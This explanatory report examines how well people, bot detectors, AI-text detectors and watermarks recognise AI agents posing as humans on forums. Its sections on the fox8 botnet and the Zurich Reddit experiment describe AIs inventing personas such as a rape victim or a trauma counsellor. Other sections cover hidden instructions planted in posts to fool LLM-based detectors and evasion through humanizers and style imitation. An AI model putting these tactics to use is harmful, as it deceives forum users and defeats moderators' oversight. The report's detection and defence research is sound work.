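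It is unclear how much experience helps. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy in Jones and Bergen's experiments. In Zhao and colleagues' study, frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers but no better at identifying the human ones. Practice at the task itself may help more. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils voted on which player in a group game was an AI, and their odds of being right rose by about a fifth with each round.

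### Groups, voices and friends

Forum users mostly read conversations among several people, often without joining in. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo et al., 2025) paired real Reddit discussions with model-written threads that had the same number of comments and roughly the same length. The 203 participants saw both versions side by side and picked the human one 61% of the time. They were right 66% of the time when the model was GPT-4o, but only 56% when it was the smaller Llama 3 70B. Longer threads were not reliably easier to judge.

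Readers had some ability to spot the artificial threads, since their 39% error rate was below the 50% that guessing would have produced. Bouleimen and colleagues note that it exceeds the 30% often treated as the pass mark for a Turing test, but that figure comes from Turing's prediction about how computers would perform in the year 2000. However, the models had no personas, only an instruction to behave like Reddit users, and every comment in the artificial threads came from a machine. A single AI among real people would give readers fewer clues.

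In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and AIs together in four-member chat rooms. After three minutes, everyone had to say which of the others were human. The 17 human participants reached 72% accuracy, but half of the participants they labelled human were AIs, and they recognised only 66% of the real people. If the 72% counts judgments of individual participants, these figures imply that only about 28% of those being judged were people, so someone who called everyone an AI would also have scored 72%. Di Maio and colleagues say instead that an answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right people. That would make 72% a very good score, but it is hard to reconcile with the other two figures. The AIs were fairly small open-weight models, and their messages were more than three times as long as people's.

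Judges did much worse in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which participants worked by text in teams of three and then labelled each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure". They labelled 32% of the AIs as AI, but also 28% of the people. These rates are so close that an "AI" label gives almost no information about whether a teammate is an AI. If one teammate in ten were an AI, only 11% of the teammates labelled as AI would be AIs.

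Speech has been harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded short spoken conversations between volunteers and nine AI systems, and asked 397 people to judge whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the AI systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The systems' words were mostly fine, but listeners could identify them by their regular rhythm, flat emotion and lack of "um"s and breaths. Listeners who knew AI well were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least.

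Video agents seem to have had similar problems. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) reports that 80.5% of people who had talked with a live video agent said they realised within ten seconds that it was an AI. The true share may be lower, because they were asked how long they took to notice, which told them there was something to notice. Li and colleagues collected their judgments by September 2025, and neither result necessarily holds for newer systems.

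*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI can fool people who know the person it imitates. In its Personal Imitation Game, people who know each other chat anonymously, and one of them has to work out which of the other two is a particular friend. When all the players were human, they guessed correctly in 17 of 30 rounds. The researchers then built an imitation of the lead author from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an autobiography, a personality test and ten years of private messages. When the AI played against a friend pretending to be the author, players chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. When it played against the author himself, they chose him in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result with the AI differs reliably from chance. The rules also banned personal questions, which are the obvious way to test a friend.

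The players in this experiment did not know that an AI was taking part. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. The other 14 had been looking for an impostor throughout but had assumed it was human.

### From the laboratory to the forum

Most of these experiments favoured detection because people knew that there might be a machine, could give the task their full attention and often had a real person to compare it with. The tactics that worked best for Jones and Bergen's interrogators also require a reply. Many forum readers never post, and those who do may not want to send nonsense to somebody who is probably a person. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that people ordinarily believe others are who they claim to be.

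Other conditions favoured the machine. The chats were mostly short, the partners were usually strangers, and Jones and Bergen did not pay interrogators for correct answers or tell them after each round whether they were right. On a forum, by contrast, people can check an account's history for contradictions, and regular members know things that an outsider would get wrong. Shared knowledge may be why the students did better than the Prolific participants, though most students still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human.

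There is less evidence about longer contact. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 volunteers exchanged messages for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that the study was about how people form relationships online. Some participants had moments of doubt, but on average they trusted the AI more than the human, and 46% installed a harmless app that the AI recommended, compared with 18% for the human. The sample is small and the two partners recommended different apps, so the gap is uncertain. The study does show that an AI can pass as a person for days with people who have no reason to suspect it. Apart from the University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit, the evidence comes from people who had agreed to take part in a study, and none of it covers the months or years over which forum members get to know each other.

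The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones are more capable, but not necessarily better at passing as human. GPT-5 won fewer games than GPT-4.5 had with the same persona, although the longer time limit and different participants make the comparison rough. People's expectations also change, so slang may stop working as a disguise once everyone knows that models can use it. Still, an operator can choose whichever model and prompt work best.

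It is therefore reasonable to assume that an unsuspecting reader will take a well-prompted AI for a person in a short text exchange with a stranger. That assumption is too pessimistic for AI text in a model's default style, which attentive readers recognise more often than chance, and it has less support for live voice and video. For moderators, an absence of complaints about bots is weak evidence that there are none. A member's hunch is not good enough grounds for removing someone, because people in these experiments often mistook real people for machines.

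## What happens to bot detection when the bots are language agents?

Botometer and similar detectors looked beyond the words of a single conversation for signs that simple scripts often left. Language agents can avoid leaving most of these signs.

Scripts repeated the same sentences, often on several accounts at once, whereas a language model can make the same point in new words every time and give each account its own writing style. Detectors could also identify scripts that posted at fixed intervals or replied within a second. Agents post when they find something in a thread to answer, so the timing of their posts follows that of the people in the discussion.

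Many older bots had sparse profiles, but a model can now write a biography and months of small talk for each account. An account's social network is harder to fake because it depends partly on other people. Many older bots followed strangers who ignored them, but an agent whose comments people like can earn real replies and approval.

CAPTCHAs no longer reliably keep agents out because models can solve them, and harder puzzles would shut out more people too. A CAPTCHA also checks only who is present when it is taken, so a person can pass it and then hand the account to an agent.

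### The fox8 botnet

The best-documented early case is a botnet, a group of bots under common control, that promoted cryptocurrency on Twitter. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found it because its operator had carelessly let some bots tweet ChatGPT's stock refusals, which include the phrase "as an AI language model".

Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. The phrase alone was poor evidence that an account was a bot, since 76 accounts in a sample of 100 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But several of the others kept linking to the same three websites, and 1,140 of the 9,112 accounts had linked to at least one of them. The sites were made to look like news outlets, shared an internet address and prompted visitors to install suspicious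 software. Yang and Menczer named the botnet "fox8" after one of the sites.

Each account looked ordinary on its own. Most were over seven years old and had a written profile, and many posted selfies stolen from other sites. They mixed original tweets, replies and retweets, and only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three websites. Botometer, with its threshold set at the middle of its five-point scale, flagged almost none of them.

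The fox8 accounts looked much stranger as a group. Each had about 14 followers within the botnet, whereas real users' follower counts vary enormously. Any two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had used the phrase.

Yang and Menczer also tried to identify the bots from their writing, using OpenAI's software for recognising AI text. They averaged its scores over each account's tweets and tested it on the 1,140 bots and an equal number of human accounts. At the best threshold, it scored 0.84 out of 1 on F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. But the same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, or 41%. When they inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts, only a few seemed suspicious. Some accounts had scored highly because they had posted little more than "thank you"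 or "amen".

This search would have missed an operator who had filtered out the refusals. Fox8 therefore shows that such botnets exist and what a careless one looks like, but not how common they are.

### Detectors built for language agents

Researchers have since designed detectors for these bots, some with high reported accuracy. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines an account's profile, the order of its posts, replies and retweets, and scores from two programs that look for AI-written text. It measures how regular an account's activity is by compressing the record of its actions like a computer file, because repetitive records shrink more. The detector classified 98.5% of accounts correctly on the fox8 data and 97.5% on BotSim-24, a dataset that includes simulated bots.

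These figures are weak evidence of how well the detector would work on live accounts. The training and test bots all came from the fox8 botnet, so the test measured how well the detector could find more bots from the same operator. Researchers had collected the human accounts years before ChatGPT existed. A detector could therefore score well by learning what cryptocurrency profiles looked like in 2023, much as older detectors had learned which accounts tweeted about earthquakes.

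Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their detector did just as well on fox8 with only the profile data, and better on BotSim-24, at 99%. Adding data on writing and behaviour, which ought to reveal a language agent, did not improve accuracy. Several other detectors also exceeded 96% on fox8 after training on part of it, while Botometer, which had not been trained on the botnet, missed nearly all of it. Once somebody has found part of a botnet, finding the rest may be fairly easy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only English-language Twitter data.

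Other detectors focus on who follows and replies to whom. Earlier simulated language agents were vulnerable to this approach because they formed few connections. In three such simulations, fewer than 2% of pairs were connected by any chain of follows. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this weakness with a system called GraphMind. They trained small open-weight models on connections between real Twitter users, then simulated a network of 1,000 bots. The average distance between two bots was 4.77 steps, close to the 4.7 measured among people. Each network took about 18 hours to generate on one consumer graphics card.

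Bu and colleagues report that network-based detectors had F1 scores of 60–70% against these bots, compared with 85–95% on older datasets. That comparison overstates how well the older detectors worked, because they scored only 45–58% on TwiBot-22, the large Twitter collection used to train them. F1 also depends on the share of bots in the data, which makes scores from different collections hard to compare. Half of the accounts in the GraphMind test were bots, so labeling every account a bot would have scored 67%.

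A better comparison is between GraphMind's bots with and without their special training. Three network-based detectors scored between 80% and 85% against the untrained bots and between 60% and 69% against the trained ones, so realistic connections made detection harder. But the bots built their network in a simulation, where no real person had to decide whether to follow them and no platform checked where they logged in.

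### When the detector is a language model too

Some newer detectors use a language model to classify an account as bot or human from its profile and posts. This approach needs little training and produces a written explanation, but it gives the account's operator a way to influence the result. The model receives its instructions and the account's posts as one piece of text, so it may follow instructions hidden in the posts.

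Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, tested this weakness on 1,000 bots and 1,000 people from an older Twitter collection. They either had a language model rewrite the bots' posts to sound more legitimate or added hidden instructions aimed at the detector. The hidden instructions reduced accuracy more, to 42–57% for the two useful models, which is about what guessing would achieve. A third model had labeled nearly every account human even before the attacks.

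Orenstein and Birman then built a defence called LSABRE, which first uses several models to check the text for tampering. The table gives averages for the two useful models and the result with the defence.

| | Accuracy | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 93% | 13% |
| Attack, no defence | 73% | 56% | 11% |
| Attack, with LSABRE | 86% | 86% | 13% |

The defence recovered most of the lost accuracy, but Orenstein and Birman had chosen its components for their performance against these same attacks, so it might do worse against new ones. Its false positive rate is a bigger problem. Among a million accounts of which 1% were bots, the defended detector would flag about 8,600 bots and 129,000 people, so only about 6% of the accounts it flagged would be bots. The test also used ordinary Twitter bots from an older collection, which were not designed as language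 agents.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The most direct evidence from a live community comes from an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to comment on 1,061 of these posts.

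The unpublished draft *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content, and the software posted it after a random delay. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI. They excluded posts that were later deleted, which reduced the number of posts from 1,061 to 478.

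| Source of the comments | What the AI had to work with | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | The post and guesses about its author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-style AI | The post, with training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Reddit users | | 3% | 2–3% |

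Guessing the author's personal details made hardly any difference. The accounts also earned over 10,000 "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

The gap between the AIs and people is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers did not randomly assign any posts to human commenters. Their 3% baseline covers comments by ordinary users, who chose which posts to answer and may have put in little effort, whereas each AI comment was chosen over 15 alternatives. The draft partly addresses this by comparing the AIs with experienced users who had already earned many deltas, and the personalised AI ranked above 98% of them. But the researchers also discarded more than half of their posts, and users might delete their posts for reasons related to how the argument went. The Decoder's *Researchers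 used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, apparently without those exclusions.

The AIs also lied about who they were. The forum's moderators reported that some claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*). Their success therefore doesn't show whether the AIs argued better than people or merely invented more persuasive life stories. Alpert and Adams add in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (2025) that some of the accounts the AIs persuaded may have been bots too.

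It is also unclear how much the users' silence shows, because some may have had doubts and kept quiet. The forum's Rule 3 apparently discouraged people from accusing others of being bots, since the moderators had to explain in their announcement that it did not prevent discussion of the fake accounts. A researcher had also reviewed every comment, so the experiment does not show that a fully automatic agent would have gone unnoticed for four months.

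The moderators learned of the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended, and told the community on April 26, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of the released comments. The forum bans undisclosed AI content. The moderators complained that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments approved by the university's ethics commission to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. The researchers had even told the models that the users had given informed consent. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

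The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but judged the risks minimal, and the researchers decided not to publish. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That approach avoids experimenting on people without their consent, but it cannot test whether a live community or Reddit's filters would detect the bots.

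The researchers said that Reddit's automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of their 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. A shadowban hides an account's posts from everyone else without telling its owner. Users could not have become suspicious of comments they couldn't see, which is another reason to be careful about interpreting their silence.

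Reddit has not explained what triggered the bans. Its filters may have used records that outsiders cannot see, which convincing prose would not disguise, or they might equally have reacted to public behaviour that resembled spam. Either way, 62% is a weak estimate of the share of language agents Reddit can catch, because one team ran all 34 accounts and a single shared mistake could have exposed many of them. Nobody outside Reddit knows how many real people the same filters ban.

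Blocking an account is also easier than working out what it is doing. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had detected many of the accounts but had not known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The remaining 13 accounts were still active when the moderators made their announcement.

### Looking for accounts that act together

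An operator with many accounts usually wants them to achieve something together, such as promoting a website or making an opinion look popular. The similarity-based methods that Cresci and colleagues defended look for signs of this common purpose, whether or not any one account seems human.

For shared links, a simple measure is

similarity = links both accounts shared ÷ √(links shared by A × links shared by B)

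If two accounts each shared 10 different links and had 8 in common, their similarity would be 8 ÷ √(10 × 10) = 0.8. Researchers choose a threshold above which they treat two accounts as connected. More refined versions give rare links more weight, because two people who share the same obscure website have much more in common than two who share a story from a national newspaper.

This approach suits language agents because rewording a message does not change the website it promotes. The fox8 accounts had links, hashtags and retweets in common, even though a model wrote at least some of their tweets. Searching for similar wording may work much less well. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where four accounts produced 32% of all comments. It concludes that one person controlled all four, although each account's comments were more varied than normal.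 The accounts were conspicuous because they posted so much, but an operator trying to imitate a crowd of people would have good reason to post less.

Agents can also pursue a common aim by posting different links at different times in separate conversations, which leaves fewer similarities to measure. The Zurich accounts, for example, had no website to promote. A lower similarity threshold would catch more of these accounts but also flag more people who happen to agree.

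Real political movements are especially at risk of being mistaken for botnets. Suppose a union emails its members a petition and suggests a hashtag. Hundreds of people may post the same link within an hour, retweet each other and follow the same organisers. Some may have opened accounts just for the campaign. They could easily look more coordinated on the similarity measure than a careful botnet, and a platform that removed them would silence the kind of collective action that astroturfers try to fake.

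The choice of comparison group matters. Yang and Menczer compared fox8 with other accounts that had posted about AI, because randomly chosen Twitter users would hardly have interacted with each other. For a suspected political botnet, the right comparison would be a genuine campaign of similar size, whose members also have reasons to act together. Yang and Menczer warn that such methods can be very precise in a particular case but often carry over poorly to others.

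A platform can then check whether the accounts in a suspicious group share devices, phone numbers or internet addresses. A single match isn't conclusive, since union members may post from the same office, but several together can help distinguish fifty people from one person with fifty accounts. Outside researchers who lack these records can show that accounts acted together, but often can't tell whether the accounts belonged to a botnet or a group of friends.

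## Can software recognise AI-written text without a watermark?

Researchers and moderators who lack a platform's private records can still examine the posts. A *text detector* is software that estimates from a text alone whether a language model wrote it. Universities increasingly use text detectors on students' work, and the best detectors now make few mistakes on essays and articles. They are less reliable on online discussion, where posts are short, many people edit with AI, and some operators disguise their bots' writing.

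### How text detectors work

Most text detectors look for statistical patterns. The simplest measure *perplexity*, which is how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. A model writes by repeatedly choosing likely next words, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", or how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence. DetectGPT makes many small changes to a text and checks how much less probable each one makes it. Changes to AI text usually lower its probability more than changes to human text do, because the model had already chosen probable wording.

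Other statistical detectors learn from labelled examples, as Botometer did. Pangram, a commercial detector, is trained on human texts paired with closely matching AI versions. Outsiders cannot always tell how a commercial detector works. Epoch AI, a research group, says that GPTZero, a competitor of Pangram, relies on perplexity and burstiness, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as a neural network trained on human and AI text.

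The alternative is to ask a general-purpose language model whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Such a model can use the meaning as well as the wording, and might detect, for example, that a speaker's answers are inconsistent.

### Results on essays and articles

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 established authors and dated from before 2022. Three recent models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote the AI passages, either from a basic prompt or by imitating an author after seeing five samples of that author's work.

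| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, basic prompt | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| The same, scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

A detector with no false positives in 495 passages could still have a true false-positive rate of about 0.6%, or somewhat more here because each author supplied several passages. Even so, these results are far better than anything Botometer achieved. They also show that evading detection some of the time takes little effort, since the imitations needed only five samples and no special software.

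*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an earlier audit by Jabarian and Imas (2025), also ranked Pangram first. Its main results overstate every detector's accuracy somewhat, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same texts they tested the detectors on. With one fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram still flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed 1% to 3% of the AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them. At the same threshold, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

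Detectors that do well in such tests can still disagree about real publications. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled AI-written. Nobody knows which detector was right. Newspaper articles can mix human and AI writing, while test passages are usually entirely one or the other.

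### Results on conversations and replies

*Inverse Turing Bench* compares the two kinds of detector on chat. It uses 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's Turing test. In each pair, one witness is a human and the other is an AI, and the detector has to pick the human.

| Judge | All pairs | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89% | Little difference | Little difference |
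| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| The original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The persona that fooled people also fooled the language models, presumably because they too relied on whether a participant sounded like an AI assistant. It barely affected GPTZero, so the slang and short answers evidently left other statistical traces intact. But GPTZero identified the rule-based chatbot ELIZA in only 59% of pairs, while both language models always identified it. ELIZA's lines lack the patterns that GPTZero associates with language models.

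GPTZero's 89% accuracy overstates how well it would do on a forum, because it was choosing which of two conversations involved the AI. It only had to score the AI higher than the person, even if both scores were too high or too low. When it judged each conversation separately, its accuracy fell to 77%. The AI witnesses were also older models, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and the interrogators were trying to expose them, which may have produced more clues than ordinary chat does.

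Social media replies are shorter still. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies in the style of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones. The classifier was right at least 85% of the time when the models had only a description of the user, and about 70–80% of the time after the researchers tried to make the replies more human.

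The models differed from people most consistently in toxicity and emotional tone. Word length also distinguished them, as did hashtags and emojis on X. Giving the models examples of a user's past replies or relevant earlier posts made their text harder to detect, while persona descriptions helped little or not at all. Pagan and colleagues also had each model write 20 replies and kept the one that a second classifier rated most human, a process an operator could automate. This usually lowered detection accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points.

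The replies that were harder to detect were also less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. This matters to a researcher who wants to simulate that user, but not much to a propagandist, who has their own message. The study is limited as evidence about real bots because most of the models it tested were small, although the one large model was no harder to detect. The classifier had also been trained on text from the same model it was judging, an advantage that a moderator facing an unknown bot would not have.

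### Is there a limit to detection?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that there is a limit to how well any text detector can perform, which depends on how much human and machine writing differ. They measure the difference by *total variation distance* (TV), the largest gap, across all properties a text might have, between how often a property occurs in machine text and in human text. TV is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

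"The detector flags this text" is itself a property, so the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. Applying this limit at every possible threshold gives a ceiling on the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC reported for Botometer:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 11% |
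| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The theorem leaves the size of TV open. Sadasivan and colleagues found some evidence that it shrinks as models improve, but test results suggest it is still large for long texts. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught 90% of the style imitations and flagged no human passages, which implies a TV of around 0.9 or more for that material. For the replies that Pagan and colleagues studied, an accuracy of 75% on equal numbers of human and AI texts implies a TV of at least about 0.5. Much AI text can therefore be detected today, but that may not remain so.

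Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the ceiling applies to a single sample, whereas a social media account usually has many posts. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 60% of a bot's posts and 40% of a person's. One post is weak evidence, but in 100 independent posts the bot would use the phrase about 60 times and the person about 40 times, so a cut-off of 50 would be right about 98% of the time. The number of posts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the difference between human and machine writing requires four times as many posts. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

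The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that all the posts come from one source and, in the basic version, that they are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues also show that related posts provide less information, so a detector needs more of them. An operator can make detection harder by giving each account only a few posts or by mixing AI posts with a person's.

Treating all people as one source also causes errors, because individuals have their own writing habits. Someone whose writing resembles a model's will write that way in post after post, so collecting more of their posts raises the detector's confidence in the wrong answer. This may partly explain why Yang and Menczer's search for the fox8 bots flagged so many ordinary users even though it averaged scores over whole accounts.

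### Who is likely to be misjudged

Detectors work less well on short posts. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) found that every detector it tested performed worse when essays were cut from about 300 words to as few as 50. According to *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), scores for human texts vary more as the texts get shorter, so a threshold that rarely flags people's essays may flag many more of their comments. The paper proposes that detectors return "not enough text" when they cannot make a useful judgment.

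The commercial detectors performed fairly well on short passages in Jabarian and Imas's audit. On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. These rates are low for a classroom, but on a large forum where most posts are human, they could produce more false flags than correct ones. GPTZero also missed up to 20% of short AI reviews and blog posts, compared with 7% for Pangram.

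The best-known bias in AI-text detectors is against people writing in a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) explains that the misjudged essays had low perplexity, meaning that each next word was easy to predict. A limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable, and simple detectors treat this as a sign of AI.

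Newer commercial detectors seem to have largely fixed the bias against non-native English writers in essays. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, checked applications to an American master's programme from before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. International applicants and those who had taken an English test were no more likely to be flagged. But the essays were 250 to 500 words long and written for a competitive programme, so these results are weak evidence of how detectors would treat a hurried comment by someone still learning English. The detection company Turnitin reported that its detector still showed a gap between native and non-native writers in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

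Freely available detectors can be much worse. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before 2023, and found false positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. After professional human editors corrected the manuscripts, the rates rose for some detectors and fell for others. A volunteer moderator who picks a free tool without checking its error rate could therefore ban many people who wrote their own posts.

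Detectors have most trouble with text that a person writes and then edits with AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model improve the prose of 306 research abstracts from 2013–15, none of which Pangram or GPTZero had flagged. After the edits, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The model had rewritten the text, and its instructions allowed more than grammar corrections, so these flags were not exactly mistakes. But the ideas and findings were still the researchers' own.

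Karr and colleagues then ran their AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection. The two detectors then flagged at most about 4% of them. Pangram had resisted a different humanizer in Jabarian and Imas's audit, so whether evasion works seems to depend on the humanizer and the detector version. When it does work, a detector mainly catches people who are not trying to hide their use of AI.

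### From the text to the person

Even a detector that classified every text correctly would be a poor test of whether a person is taking part. Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are bots, and 20% of the 950 people polish their posts with AI. The detector would flag all 50 bots and 190 people, so 79% of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. As more people use AI to write, AI wording becomes weaker evidence of who is behind an account. In Isley and colleagues' study, 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written. These applicants were real people, although they had broken the programme's rules.

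Someone who has been wrongly accused also has few ways to contest the accusation. Plagiarism software can show the passage that a writer copied, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out that a text detector gives only a verdict and a score, which nobody can check against a source. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories and asking the author to explain the work. A university can ask for this evidence, but a forum member who typed a comment straight into the browser will have no drafts to show.

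A correct "human" verdict settles just as little, because a bot may be reposting people's words.

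## What can a text watermark show, and who marks text today?

A text watermark is a pattern that a company hides in its language model's word choices. Because the company controls how the model picks each word, it can leave firmer evidence of where a text came from than a text detector can infer from style. Since August 2026, European law has required AI companies to mark their output so that machines can recognise it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now watermark at least some of the text their models write.

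### How a mark gets into the words

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Watermarks use small choices between words that most readers would not care about. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word might well be "overcast" or "grey".

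The simplest scheme to follow is one that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, and that Adobe's *The AI Watermark Paradox* also explains. At each step, the software does four things:

1. It combines a secret key with the last token, or the last few, to get a number that looks random.
2. It uses that number to split all the possible next tokens into favoured ones and others.
3. It raises the probabilities of the favoured tokens somewhat.
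4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

The split depends on the preceding tokens, so "grey" can be a favoured word in one sentence and not in the next. If only one word makes sense, the model will nearly always write it, whichever group it is in.

To check a text, a detector uses the key to reconstruct the split at every position and counts the favoured tokens. It needs neither the prompt nor the model. It then calculates how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

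z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here *g* is the number of favoured tokens, *T* is the length of the text in tokens, and γ (gamma) is the share of possible tokens in the favoured group. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured tokens over the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Suppose γ is 0.5, 65% of the tokens in a marked text are favoured, and every word is one token. A 200-word text would then contain 130 favoured words, 30 more than the 100 expected by chance, which gives a z of 4.2.

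| Length in words | z | Unmarked texts that would score as high |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5 | 1 in 15 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 1 in 59 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

No threshold works for a 25-word post, because one low enough to flag a watermarked post of that length would also flag about one in 15 unmarked posts. A text has to be four times as long to double its score.

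The last column shows the main advantage of watermarks over ordinary text detectors. Its values come from arithmetic and do not depend on the writer's style, so people writing in a second language are no more likely than anyone else to match the pattern by accident. The arithmetic assumes that each token is separate evidence. A text that repeats one phrase many times can break that assumption, unless the detector counts the phrase only once.

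A company could also hide a pattern in the characters. Goedecke, a software developer, describes replacing every third space with one of a slightly different width, which is easier to add than a pattern in the words. But anyone can remove the pattern by retyping the text or running it through a program that standardises the spaces. Anthropic and OpenAI say their watermarks add no special characters.

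### Marking text without changing the odds

ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* objects that a model will sometimes choose a less precise word because the watermark favours it. That is a fair criticism of the scheme above, since its third step changes the model's word probabilities. Other schemes keep those probabilities and change only the source of the randomness used to pick each word.

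The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed one in 2022, while working at OpenAI. The key and the preceding tokens give each possible next token a number *r* between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that the model gave the token, the software picks the token with the largest value of

r^(1/p)

Averaged over all the numbers the key might produce, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *r*, and a detector with the key can check for that.

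SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, gets a similar result with a knockout tournament. The software draws several candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear more than once. The key determines a score of 0 or 1 for each token. The software pairs the candidates, keeps the one with the higher score in each pair, and settles ties at random. The winners go on to the next round, with new scores from the key, until one token is left.

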